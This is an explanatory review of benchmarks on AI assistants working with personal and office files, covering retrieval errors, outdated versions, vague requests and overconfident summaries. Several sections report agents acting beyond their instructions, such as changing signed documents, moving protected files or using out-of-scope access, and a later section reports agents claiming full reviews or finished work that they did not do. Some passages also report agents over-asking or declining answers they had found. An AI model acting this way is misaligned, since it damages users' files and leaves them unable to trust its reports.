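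For private facts, two other explanations are more likely. The system may have read the right file without citing it, since it often left out references and the score counts only files that a system retrieved or referenced. It may also have read a different file containing the same fact. Such alternatives should be common, because the collections hold at least two independent items for each key fact and the annotators marked only a minimal set of files. Changing a fact in the files and asking again would show whether the answer depends on the files.

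Failing to cite a file is a smaller fault than inventing an answer, but the user may not be able to tell which has happened. If the landlord's assistant gives a rent without naming a document, the landlord doesn't know which file to open to check it.

### Records that belong to someone else

The question about a user's weekly health habits, which four systems got wrong in four different ways, also shows how the search method affects the type of error. Standard retrieval probably returned the Walmart report because company reports use the word "health" in their disclosures, so the passage scored as close to the question's topic. The report probably came from FinanceBench, a collection of public company documents that the researchers used to fill out the analyst's files.

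Yang and colleagues suggest that Search-R1 gave generic advice because a model may give a safe, general answer when personal files look different from its training data, but this is a guess about a single output. The health journal that the GPT-5.2 agent invented is easier to detect than the other errors because its name does not appear in any folder listing.

ChatGPT Agent Mode came closest, but mistook the pet's routine for the owner's. None of the search methods would have prevented this, because a vet's notes on weight, exercise and appointments are close in topic to a person's own and contain many of the same words. The request used the word "my", but people rarely write their names in their own running logs. The only record in the folder with a name on it may be about the dog, a parent or a partner, and the assistant may not know whose name it is.

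Yang and colleagues propose that assistants keep an explicit record of the people and animals in a user's files. The idea is sensible, but they did not test it.

It is unclear how often assistants mix up people. As indirect evidence, the researchers cite ChatGPT Agent Mode's factual scores, which were 90.3% on the legal executive's files and 31.2% on the student's. The legal executive's files are mostly formal documents with clear roles, while the student's involve overlapping friends, family and projects. But the two collections also differ in file type. Images, video and audio make up about two thirds of the student's files, while documents make up 80% of the legal executive's. A system that struggles with video would show the same gap even if it never confused two people. Comparing only the questions that depend on documents would help separate the two causes.

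The pattern is also less general than Yang and colleagues claim. They describe the legal executive as easiest, the analyst as intermediate and the student as hardest across all families of methods. But on factual questions, four of the nine systems scored lower on the analyst than on the student. Standard retrieval, for example, got 23.6% on the analyst's questions and 24.2% on the student's. The analyst's files are tidy, and nearly all of them are documents, so complicated social relationships are unlikely to explain her low scores.

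### Files that differ mainly in their dates

The analyst's files may also be hard because they include company reports from successive quarters, which use much the same wording about different periods. These reports are near-duplicates for a search by topic, although each is a valid final document.

The file scores fit this explanation. All five systems that used similarity search had their lowest factual F1 on the analyst's files, while all four that listed and opened files had theirs on the student's. The contrast holds even when the model is the same:

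| Factual file F1, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Student | Legal executive | Analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated similarity search | 26.9% | 35.7% | 17.0% |
| Listing and opening | 21.8% | 33.1% | 24.4% |

A report's file name often gives the company and the year, which an assistant can see in a listing but which have little effect on a topic score. That could explain the reversal, though nobody has tested it directly. Better file scores did not lead to better answers. On the analyst's questions, similarity search led to 36.4% correct answers, compared with 20.7% for listing and opening files. Similarity search fetched extra reports, which lowered its precision, but the right one was presumably among them often enough for the model to use it.

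HippoCamp is a weak test of version conflicts, such as a draft contract that disagrees with the final one. To make each fictional user consistent, the researchers removed items that contradicted one another, and their clean-up rules for system files included a search for near-duplicates. Real folders probably contain more contradictions than these do.

### Old versions in office folders

Workspace-Bench deliberately includes old versions of files. Tang and colleagues built five workspaces, for an operations manager, a logistics manager, a product manager, a software developer and a researcher, with 20,476 files in all. Language models generated the folder structures, including redundant folders, ambiguous names and archives. The files are public documents, along with emails, meeting notes and reports that language models wrote to go with them. The clutter is therefore simulated, though domain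 experts reviewed it.

Twenty-five annotators created 388 tasks and marked the files needed for each, an average of 4.7 per task. In 136 of the tasks, the assistant has to trace files' versions or origins, for example by working out which file replaced which. An AI judge scores each result against about 19 yes-or-no criteria.

The researchers ran their comparison on a representative subset of 100 tasks. The best system, the model GLM-5.1 in the DeepAgent harness, met 61.0% of the criteria. Human experts met 80.7%, but they were free to use AI agents, so their score doesn't show how well people do alone. The abstract gives an average of 43.3% for the AI systems, which matches the mean of all 28 published combinations of model and harness. The results section gives 45.1%, but this covers only 15 of the combinations, so the abstract's figure is the better one to use.

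A system can meet 61% of the criteria while fully completing far fewer than 61% of the tasks. A quarter of the criteria in the full benchmark check basics such as the output's name, format and location, which an assistant can get right even when it relies on an old file. The best system met every criterion in 16 of the 100 tasks, and at least 90% of the criteria in 29. These lower figures are the relevant ones for a user who plans to send the result to someone without checking it.

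Tracing versions and origins and combining files of different formats were among the weakest skills for most systems. Tang and colleagues measured each skill by the share of relevant tasks in which a system met at least 70% of the criteria. DeepAgent with GLM-5.1 reached that threshold in nearly half of the tasks that involved exploring folders and in about 30% of those that involved mixed formats.

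These scores don't measure the choice of version separately, because most tasks need several skills at once. An assistant could fail a tracing task by picking last year's price list, or by picking the right one and then misreading a column. The researchers classified most failed criteria as missing content or faulty reasoning, and they had no separate category for using the wrong version. The benchmark is therefore decent evidence that assistants handle tasks with several versions badly, but it provides little evidence of how often they open the wrong one. Running each task twice, with and without the old versions in the folder, and comparing the results would be more informative.

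In one logistics task, the assistant had to produce a plan for the second half of the year from four files, including an annual plan, a separate plan for the second half and a record of which modules were complete. The two plans cover some of the same months, so the assistant had to decide which to follow if they differed. Only two of the 28 combinations met more than half of the 19 criteria. The published counts don't show how many of the other 26 went wrong by following the wrong plan.

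Most scores were lower on harder tasks, which included those that depended on tracing versions. The average fell from 51.4% of criteria met on easy tasks to 35.7% on hard ones. The best system was an exception, scoring 59.2% on easy tasks and 60.5% on hard ones. A better combination of model and harness can apparently handle hard tasks about as well as easy ones.

The harness sometimes made a large difference. Grok 4.3 met 13.8% of the criteria in DeepAgent and 36.9% in OpenAI's Codex. GLM-5.1's average varied less, from 53.1% to 61.0%, but its results on individual tasks varied widely between harnesses. On one task, a strategy presentation based on seven files, it met 21 of 25 criteria in OpenClaw and none in DeepAgent, even though DeepAgent was its best harness overall. One success with an assistant is therefore a weak reason to trust it with the next job, even a similar one.

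### When the deciding fact is in a conversation

Sometimes no file shows which version counts. The landlord may have told her assistant last Tuesday that the tenant had signed at £975, but never renamed the draft. An assistant that searches only her folders would miss this, however well it searched.

*OdysseyBench* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests this problem with 602 office tasks that use Word, Excel, PDF, email and calendar files. The final request states the goal but omits the details, which the assistant must find in its earlier conversations with the user. For the 302 tasks written from scratch, these conversations cover at least five days and include small talk. Language models wrote the conversations, and in them the assistant only pretends to carry out the user's instructions. In real use, the assistant would have changed some of the files along the way, and its own half-finished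 copies would be among the versions it has to choose from.

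## Tests with unclear requests and unstated preferences

An assistant can open the right files and still do the wrong job because the request left out a detail or the assistant ignored one. To measure this, researchers take a request that assistants can normally handle, remove part of it, and record whether the assistant asks about the gap or carries on. In one large test, assistants were more likely to ask when they couldn't tell what to produce than when they could finish the job but might break an unstated rule, which is the more dangerous situation for someone's files.

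### Four ways to misread a goal

Sometimes the assistant guesses a missing detail. For example, a landlord asks how much rent her tenant owes but gives no date. The assistant counts only up to the end of last month, which leaves out a payment that fell due yesterday.

A literal reading can defeat the purpose of a request. The landlord asks the assistant to rename her scanned receipts by date so that she can find a given month's expenses. The assistant uses the scan dates. She scanned most of the receipts on the same afternoon, so the new names are accurate but don't show which month each expense belongs to.

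An assistant may stop following an explicit instruction partway through a long task. For example, a user asks it to sort 600 files into folders by year and to leave anything about a 2019 dispute where it is. The assistant does so for the first few hundred files, then starts moving the dispute papers too.

Finally, the assistant may do more than the user asked. For example, a user wants a tenant's phone number corrected in one letter, and the assistant changes it in every document that contains it, including the signed agreement. Some of the deletions described earlier also went far beyond the request, though mostly because of a mistaken file path.

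Better questions can't fix every misread goal. Asking the user can supply a missing detail, and it may expose a literal reading that makes no sense. But it helps little with the dispute papers, because the landlord had already given that instruction.

### Why assistants guess

Suppose a test gives one point for the right result and nothing otherwise, and nobody is available to answer questions. An assistant that guesses with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, while one that stops to ask scores zero. A model trained on tasks scored like this will learn to guess. Companies have not made public how much of their training works this way, but some published tests do. Vidgen and colleagues' office tasks, for example, did not allow clarifying questions.

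*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how such scoring can change a ranking. The assistants it tested could ask questions but never got a reply. The harness NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs with unclear requests, while three other harnesses asked in 8.5% to 10.7%. NullClaw's success rate was 2.3 points below Codex's, but *AM-Bench* estimates that it would have been 6.4 points above Codex's if someone had answered every question.

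Training can also make assistants less reluctant to ask questions. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to judge when a question is worth asking. The agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in a test set called IN3, and decided correctly whether to ask on about 84% of vague and clear instructions combined. However, asking before answering a single instruction is easier than noticing missing information halfway through a filing job.

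Assistants also fail because they seldom revisit an early assumption, even when evidence contradicts it, as in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that agents that corrected a missed instruction or a failed tool call partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Some of that difference may be because easier tasks leave more room for recovery.

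Instructions can also disappear during a long session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session outgrows the limit, the harness may replace the older part with a summary. A summary of two hours of sorting will probably record which folders are finished, but it may leave out "don't move the dispute papers", because that instruction produced no activity to summarise. The model then has no reason to suspect that the rule existed. This cause of errors is plausible but poorly measured. Huang and colleagues advise harness developers to keep the user's requirements available whenever they assemble the text that the model sees, but they did not test how often requirements get lost.

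### When a question is worth asking

Asking is worthwhile if

p × C > q

where p is the chance that the assistant's reading is wrong, C is the cost of undoing the result and q is the cost of the question. With a 30% chance of error and 40 minutes to undo it, guessing costs 12 minutes on average. A one-minute question therefore saves 11 minutes. At these costs, asking pays whenever the chance of error exceeds 2.5%. If the mistake would take only a minute to fix, such as a column that is too narrow, the same 30% chance costs 18 seconds and the assistant should just get on with it.

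The rule's main assumption is that the assistant notices the ambiguity. If the assistant puts the chance of a wrong reading at 1% when it is really 30%, it will calculate an expected loss of 24 seconds and go ahead without asking, even though it has applied the rule correctly. An assistant that notices only a quarter of unclear requests saves an average of 2.75 minutes per unclear request instead of 11.

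The rule also assumes that the answer will make the request clear. The landlord might reply "the usual one", which helps only if the files show what is usual. If questions prevent only half of the wrong readings, the saving falls to five minutes. If she has gone to lunch, a one-minute question may delay the work by an hour, unless the assistant can continue with parts that don't depend on the answer.

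The estimate that a mistake wastes 40 minutes holds only if someone notices the mistake and can undo it. If a wrong insurance total goes unnoticed into a tax return, the harm is of a different kind. When an assistant might delete the only copy of a file, there may be no sensible number of minutes to put into the formula, and even a small chance of error justifies asking the user first.

Before asking, the assistant should look for the answer itself. An old email from the accountant may say "year to 5 April", and the assistant can read it without bothering the landlord. It can also state its assumption and proceed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research assistants given vague questions, separates agents that asked, agents that stated an assumption and went ahead, and agents that showed no sign of noticing a problem. The last two may produce the same total, but only a stated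 assumption gives the landlord something to correct. Stating an assumption while proceeding works well for a sum but badly for a deletion, because she reads the assumption after the files have gone.

### Removing details from requests

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks from three existing benchmarks and had a language model remove one or two details from each request. They then ran the tasks with and without a tool that let the assistant ask the user questions. A second language model, given the original request, played the user. It answered questions about the missing details and told the assistant to use its judgement on anything else.

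The table gives their results on 100 tasks that require an assistant to choose and use software tools. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Full request | Detail removed | Detail removed, questions allowed | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
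| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

By asking questions, each model recovered between 43% and 67% of the score it had lost. The scores in the first column are perfect because the researchers kept only tasks that those three models had solved at least once. They also chose half of the altered requests because agents had consistently failed without the missing detail. The drop therefore shows what happens when an important detail is missing, not how often ordinary requests lack one.

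When the missing detail was a rule or threshold, the models succeeded on only 31% to 37% of tasks without asking. They succeeded on 75% to 92% when it was background knowledge, apparently because they could infer it, though only about a dozen tasks were of this kind.

Questions helped less with office work, raising success by only four to seven points on 85 altered requests from a simulated software company whose tasks involve a shared file store. These requests came from just 13 tasks, and even with full instructions the models solved only 54% to 69% of them in three attempts, which limits how much a good answer can help. This set is closer to personal files than the tool-use tasks are, so the small gain is a reason not to expect too much from questions alone.

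Huang and colleagues tested newer models and assessed whether they finished a task separately from whether they obeyed its rules. They adapted 48 practical tasks, such as setting folder permissions and transcribing audio, and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete, and the other six made the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Context means the inputs and working information, and constraints cover permitted actions, access rules and things to preserve. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

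| Version of the request | Finished the task | Obeyed the rules | Did both | Estimated success if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
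| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When requests left out the constraints, assistants finished about as many tasks as they did with complete requests, but none of those runs followed the rules. The user would have seen a finished job, whereas a missing goal tends to leave the work visibly unfinished.

Readers should interpret the zero cautiously, because the researchers scored these runs against rules that weren't in the request and that a human assistant could also have broken. The researchers also gave assistants more ways to go wrong by adding tools that reached protected information or acted outside the task's limits. In one scheduling task, the version with an ambiguous constraint prohibited clearly secret material but described tools for reading profiles as resources for submitting the work. This design probably contributed to the score of exactly zero in 2,880 runs.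 The result still suggests that assistants will use whatever access they have, so a landlord who wants them to stay out of her partner's folder should say so or, better, withhold access to it.

The last column replaces the score of each run in which the assistant asked a question with the same system's average score on the complete request. This assumes the assistant received a full and correct answer, so the estimate is generous. Even so, it rises by only three points for missing constraints, because assistants rarely asked about them. It rises by 24 points for missing goals. An assistant has an obvious reason to ask when it doesn't know what to produce, but it can proceed without asking when the goal is clear and only a rule is missing.

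Whether assistants get answers to their questions may explain why two findings appear to conflict. Pu and colleagues observed that vague phrases such as "the file" can cause assistants more trouble than leaving the detail out, because the assistant confidently assumes it knows which file is meant. Huang and colleagues found lower success with missing information than with ambiguous information, but their assistants got no answers. In the estimate with answers, assistants do better when the goal is missing than when it is ambiguous, because they are more likely to ask about an obvious gap than about a vague word. If the assistant can ask, writing "put it in the right folder" may therefore be worse than not mentioning a folder.

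*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle vague requests to change or delete something. The researchers wrote 69 software maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a project or clearing a cache, and 32 versions of each request. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target and how much damage a mistake could do. The files, tools and correct action stayed the same, so differences in behaviour came from the wording. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than necessary.

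Five combinations of model and harness crossed at least one of these boundaries in 55.8% to 67.8% of cases. The abstract gives this as a share of all runs, but the introduction gives it as a share of runs in which the agent acted, so the exact rate is uncertain. These figures are also averages over mostly vague requests, with the harness's confirmation prompts switched off. Real users would see a lower rate if their requests were clearer or they stopped some of the actions.

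The comparison between versions is more informative than the overall rate. The agents acted on the wrong target much more often when a request used a phrase such as "the old one" that could refer to several objects. They were barely less likely to act when the wording placed the same action on a shared, live system, although by the rule above an assistant should ask more often when a mistake would do more harm. The tasks concern programming infrastructure, but a user could just as naturally say "delete the old one" about two copies of a tenancy agreement.

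### Preferences that only the records show

Some requests are clear to the user only because they know their own habits. The landlord might ask the assistant to file a receipt "where I normally put them", which the assistant can work out from where several hundred earlier receipts are filed.

*MyPCBench* uses 184 tasks to test how AI assistants handle unclear requests and unstated preferences. The tasks take place on a simulated computer belonging to Michael Scott, the office manager in the television series *The Office*. The computer has 17 web applications and about 17,000 linked records, including emails, bank payments, calendar entries and food orders. The researchers based the tasks on requests from an online community of people who use OpenClaw. A language model judged each run against an average of 6.5 criteria.

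Claude Opus 4.6 met every criterion on 55.4% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 39.1% and GPT-5.4 on 23.9%. Opus met 81.8% of the individual criteria, which means that it met most of the criteria on many of the tasks it failed. It met every criterion on 36% of the tasks that touched seven or more applications, compared with 66% of those that touched only one.

Eleven tasks required working out an unstated habit, such as "What do I usually tip on food delivery?" Opus got nine of them (82%) completely right and GPT-5.4 got none, though eleven tasks is a small sample. The Claude models had a command line, which the other companies' agents lacked, and they sometimes used it to query applications directly. Adding up 300 food orders is far easier that way than by scrolling through a website. The gap may therefore reflect Claude's tools as much as its ability to infer what a person wants.

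The researchers also labelled the reasons for failed criteria. They assigned 578 labels for skipping an application that the task required, 532 for stopping too early, and only 36 for inventing facts about the user. Most of these failures came from searching too little. In file work, an assistant could make the same mistake by inferring the landlord's filing habit from the first three receipts.

*Claw-Anything* (2026) adds conflicting information. A language model simulated more than three months of activity for each fictional user, including cancelled plans, deleted notes and contradictory messages. In one pattern, the calendar shows no problem but a chat message reveals one, and the assistant has to find the message before deciding. The 200 tasks use about ten services each, with roughly 190,000 words of records.

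GPT-5.5, the best model tested, succeeded on 34.5% of attempts. It completed 53.5% of the tasks at least once in three tries but only 20% all three times, so about a third of the tasks succeeded on some tries and failed on others. Its success rate was 40.2% on the 150 tasks that used only a command line, which is the better guide to file work, and 17.3% on the 50 that also required operating a phone's screen.

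The assistant's success rate was 25.9% for explicit requests but only 6.7% for tasks in which it was supposed to anticipate a need and act unprompted. That is a reason to be wary of letting an assistant decide by itself that a folder needs tidying.

In this benchmark, the assistant most often failed by finding the relevant information and then not acting on it properly, rather than by misreading the goal. Claude Opus 4.7 also tended to ask too much or get stuck in loops, so not all the errors came from guessing. These tasks are harder than most household requests because of the number of services involved and the deliberate contradictions. Both benchmarks also used models that now have successors.

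### Requirements missed in long tasks

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built AA-Briefcase from four simulated business projects with nearly 2,000 source files. Its 91 tasks ask for documents such as financial models and board presentations, and some requirements appear only in emails, chats or meeting transcripts. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 passed more checks than any other model at the launch in June 2026, but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, or about three.

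Weaker models most often failed by missing relevant files, or by submitting unusable work or none at all. Stronger models more often failed by leaving a requirement unmet, whether stated in the task or hidden in the files. These are shares of each group's failures, so they don't show that stronger models miss more requirements overall. But when a strong model fails, the result is more likely to look like a finished document with one thing wrong, which is harder for the user to catch than a missing file.

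The stronger models passed about 55% of checks that depended only on the instructions and about 40% of those that required five or more files. Requirements scattered across files are harder to meet, but these models also missed many that were in the instructions themselves.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 now ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, followed by other models released since the launch, so the 3% shouldn't be taken as the current state of the art. The benchmark's rating combines correctness with the quality of analysis and presentation, so it can't be converted into a new share of flawless tasks.

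Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks for specified kinds of behaviour, including violations of instructions, then checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand. On two of the benchmarks, AssistantBench (errands on the web) and CORE-Bench (reproducing the computations in scientific papers), the final answer violated an explicit instruction in over 60% of failed tasks.

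This is good evidence that agents often break instructions in failed runs, but weaker evidence that breaking them causes the failures. An agent that can't find an answer may also break a rule about how to present it. Some of the instructions contradicted one another. AssistantBench's instructions required agents to return a blank if they couldn't find the information, while the surrounding software's instructions required them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. The models tested, which include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow instructions better.

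Instructions can easily conflict on a personal computer. The landlord may have a standing instruction to keep file names short and then ask for the full address in each one. The assistant will break one instruction by following the other, and it should tell her so.

### The case against frequent questions

Pu and colleagues argue that asking questions interrupts the user and delays the work, and that asking too many erodes trust. They did not measure these effects on people, but they did measure how much asking more questions helped.

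GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its runs on the tool-use tasks, often more than once, and averaged about 1.7 questions per run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 0.8. Both gained 32 percentage points from asking, so GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions for the same improvement. A language model that reviewed the questions judged that GPT-5.2 asked for too much clarification in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything. It also flagged nearly all of those runs for poorly constructed questions, most often because GPT-5.2 packed several questions into one.

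The researchers also told Sonnet different things about its user and counted the questions it asked across 300 runs. The gain here is in the share of intermediate goals Sonnet reached.

| What the assistant was told | Questions | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| The user is very busy, so interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing about the user's time | 186 | 23.3 points |
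| The user is doing other work but can answer | 241 | 23.8 points |
| The user is waiting to answer, so do not guess | 266 | 25.6 points |

The first 124 questions brought most of the benefit. The next 62 added 6.6 points, and the 80 after that added 2.3. Small differences between these figures could be chance, but the pattern is consistent with the assistant asking its most valuable questions first. One sentence about how busy the user is also seems to change how often the assistant asks.

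Caution can also keep assistants from giving correct answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that AssistantBench's instruction not to guess lowered the accuracy of some models. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the information it needed but declined to answer because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient.

Users may also stop reading the questions. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, which the company links to approval fatigue. The figure alone doesn't prove that people approve without reading, since most of the prompts may concern harmless actions. But someone who has just approved a series of harmless requests is less likely to notice when the next one is different.

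In the earlier example, with a 30% chance of error and 40 minutes at stake, a question is still worth asking if it prevents just one wrong reading in twelve, which seems to favour asking even a distracted user. But the calculation ignores how each question affects later ones. A trivial question about a column width uses up some of the attention the landlord will need when the assistant asks whether it may delete a folder.

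## Comparisons of answers and summaries with their sources

An assistant can find the right files and understand the request but still claim more than it has evidence for. Researchers test for this by comparing its report with the source text or with a log of the assistant's actions.

### Five kinds of overconfident summary

Suppose the landlord keeps six inspection notes about her flat in one folder. The latest comes from a surveyor:

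> I inspected the flat on 3 March. The kitchen walls were dry. The bathroom wall was slightly damp, probably because the extractor fan was off. I could not get into the bedroom. Please have the tenant run the fan, and I will test the bathroom again on 17 March.

She asks her assistant to go through the folder, summarise any mention of damp and add the second test to her calendar. The assistant's reply could go wrong in five ways.

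| Kind of overconfident summary | What the assistant reports | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statement | "The extractor fan is broken." | The surveyor wrote only that it was off |
| Dropped qualification | "The wall is damp because the fan was off." | The surveyor wrote "probably" |
| Conclusion broader than the source | "The rest of the flat is dry." | Nobody tested the bedroom |
| Partial search reported as complete | "I read all six notes and found no other damp." | The assistant opened four |
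| Unfinished work reported as done | "The second test is in your calendar." | The calendar command failed |

The landlord could catch the mistakes about the bedroom, the fan and the fan's role in the damp by reading the surveyor's note. She would have to look at the session log or the calendar to discover the two unopened notes or the missing calendar entry.

### Misread figures in scanned records

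Wrong figures are the simplest kind of unsupported statement, and assistants produce many when they read scans. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 70 questions about US Treasury records from 1793 to 2024. The agents had to find the right volume among 1,435 scanned files in a simulated Dropbox account, have a separate service turn its pages into text, and reply with one exact figure. Each agent tried each question three times.

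Claude Opus 5.5 got 64.8% of its attempts right and Gemini 4 Argon got 60.0%, a gap that could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Terra came last with 16.7%. In about three quarters of the 1,269 failed attempts, the models gave a wrong number, and more than a quarter of those numbers differed from the correct one in only one digit.

Misread digits caused 36% of all failures and were the most common cause for seven of the ten agents. They affected 7% of answers on clear scans and 56% on very blurry ones. Agents usually confused an 8 with a 6 or a 9. One question asked for a 1945 balance of $6,679,298,407.45, in which the 8 is faint. In 16 of the 30 attempts, agents read it as a 6, which made the answer $2,000 too low, and 11 attempts were correct. The agents could have worked out the digit by arithmetic, because other figures on the page add up to the correct balance.

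In seven of the 70 tasks, the scan was legible but the printed figure was wrong. It did not match the totals in its own table, and the answer key used the totals. Agents succeeded in 24% of attempts on these tasks, compared with 41% on the others. In 30 failed replies, the agent's own check had pointed to the right answer, but the agent reported the printed figure. Opus once wrote the correct total and then added, "My answer uses the printed figure."

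That reply is less misleading than its score suggests, since it states which figure the agent used. The grader checked only the number on the last line, so an agent that explained the discrepancy scored no better than one that concealed it. The explanation would matter more to the landlord than the choice of figure. Seven tasks are also too few to put much weight on the gap between 24% and 41%.

Grok 4.7 made cruder unsupported statements, including an answer of 1234.56. In 36 attempts it gave a number before reading any page, and in about half of its failures the figures in its reply did not appear in anything it had read.

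*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), from the software company Databricks, also uses Treasury records. It has 133 questions on 89,000 pages of Treasury Bulletins, and some require reconciling figures that later issues revised. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 34.1% with the documents supplied. Without the documents, the models scored below 5% from memory and below 12% with web access.

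The agents did better when they received the pages in a more structured form, with an average relative gain of 16.1%. On the 34.1% average, that is about 5.5 percentage points, so most of the errors remain. Databricks made the conversion tool, so it has an interest in the result. Tambi and colleagues have similar ties. They work for the company that built the simulated Dropbox, and they released the benchmark with the maker of the page-reading service.

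Both benchmarks use public records, not personal files. The landlord's bank statements are probably downloads with readable text, so misread digits would mainly affect her scanned receipts and photographed letters. The same type of error should occur there, because a blurred 8 is as hard to read on a plumber's invoice as in a Treasury volume. The error rates will probably differ, because Tambi and colleagues built their questions around cells that the page's totals could confirm, a method that favoured faint figures, and 55 of the 70 questions involve documents of at least 500 pages. A model may also have memorised some historical statistics, which would help it with public records but not with the landlord's repair bills.

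### Summaries that go further than the text

A summary can get every figure right and still claim too much. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they summarised. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion:

- dropping a quantity, so that a result about some patients becomes a result about patients in general
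- moving a finding from the past tense to the present
- turning a description into a recommendation

All three could happen to the surveyor's note. "The bathroom wall was slightly damp" might become "the bathroom has damp walls", which generalises from one wall. It might become "the bathroom wall is damp", which may be false after two weeks with the fan on. It might also become "replace the fan", which the surveyor never advised.

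Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this sort, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the researchers told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts in this respect.

The researchers also compared the models' summaries of full medical articles with ones that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a summary containing a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models, though the difference is smaller in percentages than this sounds. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained one, for example, about two thirds of the models' summaries would have.

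Some of these changes are harmless, and a general statement is sometimes justified. Peters and Chin-Yee counted departures from the original without judging whether the evidence supported the broader claim. The models they tested date from 2023 to early 2025 and have newer successors. The study is good evidence that a model can broaden a conclusion when it has the full text. But the rates could be quite different for private documents, because a scientific abstract is written to state a general finding, whereas the surveyor's note concerns one flat on one day.

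*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers about the news from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers were collected in May and June 2025, and 45% had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included claims that the cited page did not support. Accuracy problems affected 20%.

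The sourcing figure is weak evidence of how assistants handle personal files because it depends on how the products cite web pages. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three were below 25%. The broadcasters were also judging how their own journalism was handled by the products, and they want more control over its use.

The results on quotations are more relevant to personal files, since copying a sentence correctly is the same task whether it comes from a news article or a letter. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quote, 12% had significant problems with it. In one, Perplexity replaced a union leader's words "can't afford to have savage pay cuts" with "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". The meaning is close, but the new wording was in quotation marks, so a reader would take it as hers. A similar change to a quoted clause of a tenancy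 agreement could matter a good deal.

Old documents also led to errors in these comparisons. In the BBC's evaluation, Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited an article from 2006. The article was genuine, and the claim was presumably true when the article appeared. An assistant could make the same mistake with an old letter about building works.

The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier. In the BBC's share of the answers, the proportion with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%, though the methods and some product versions differed between the two rounds.

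### Partial searches reported as complete

The closest evidence for the landlord's six inspection notes comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked agents to review sets of files, such as a software team's list of planned work or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had scoped the review. Every set was small enough for the model to take in all at once. The researchers then checked the session logs to see which files the agents had opened.

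A file counted as covered if even one line found only in that file had reached the model, so a single search result was enough. Even by this generous standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because the agent either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. Overall, 55% of runs ended in a misleading report.

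| Model | Runs covering every file | Incomplete, and disclosed it | Incomplete, and did not mention it | Incomplete, and claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

The models misled in different ways. Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, but in more than a third of its runs it falsely claimed to have done a full review. Grok 4.6 rarely made that claim and usually just did not mention the gap.

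A reviewer can sometimes do a good job without opening every file, so the researchers planted defects to test whether skipping files mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file. Telling agents to divide the review among subagents (helper agents) improved coverage, but most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

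Three of the five review tasks involved software, and the agents were programming assistants, so the 67.9% shouldn't be read as a rate for household folders. A language model classified the final reports, although it worked from a program's list of unread files. But people also ask assistants to read everything in a folder of their own files and report what is there. The agents had been asked to describe their coverage, and a user who doesn't ask may hear even less about skipped files.

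### Unfinished work reported as done

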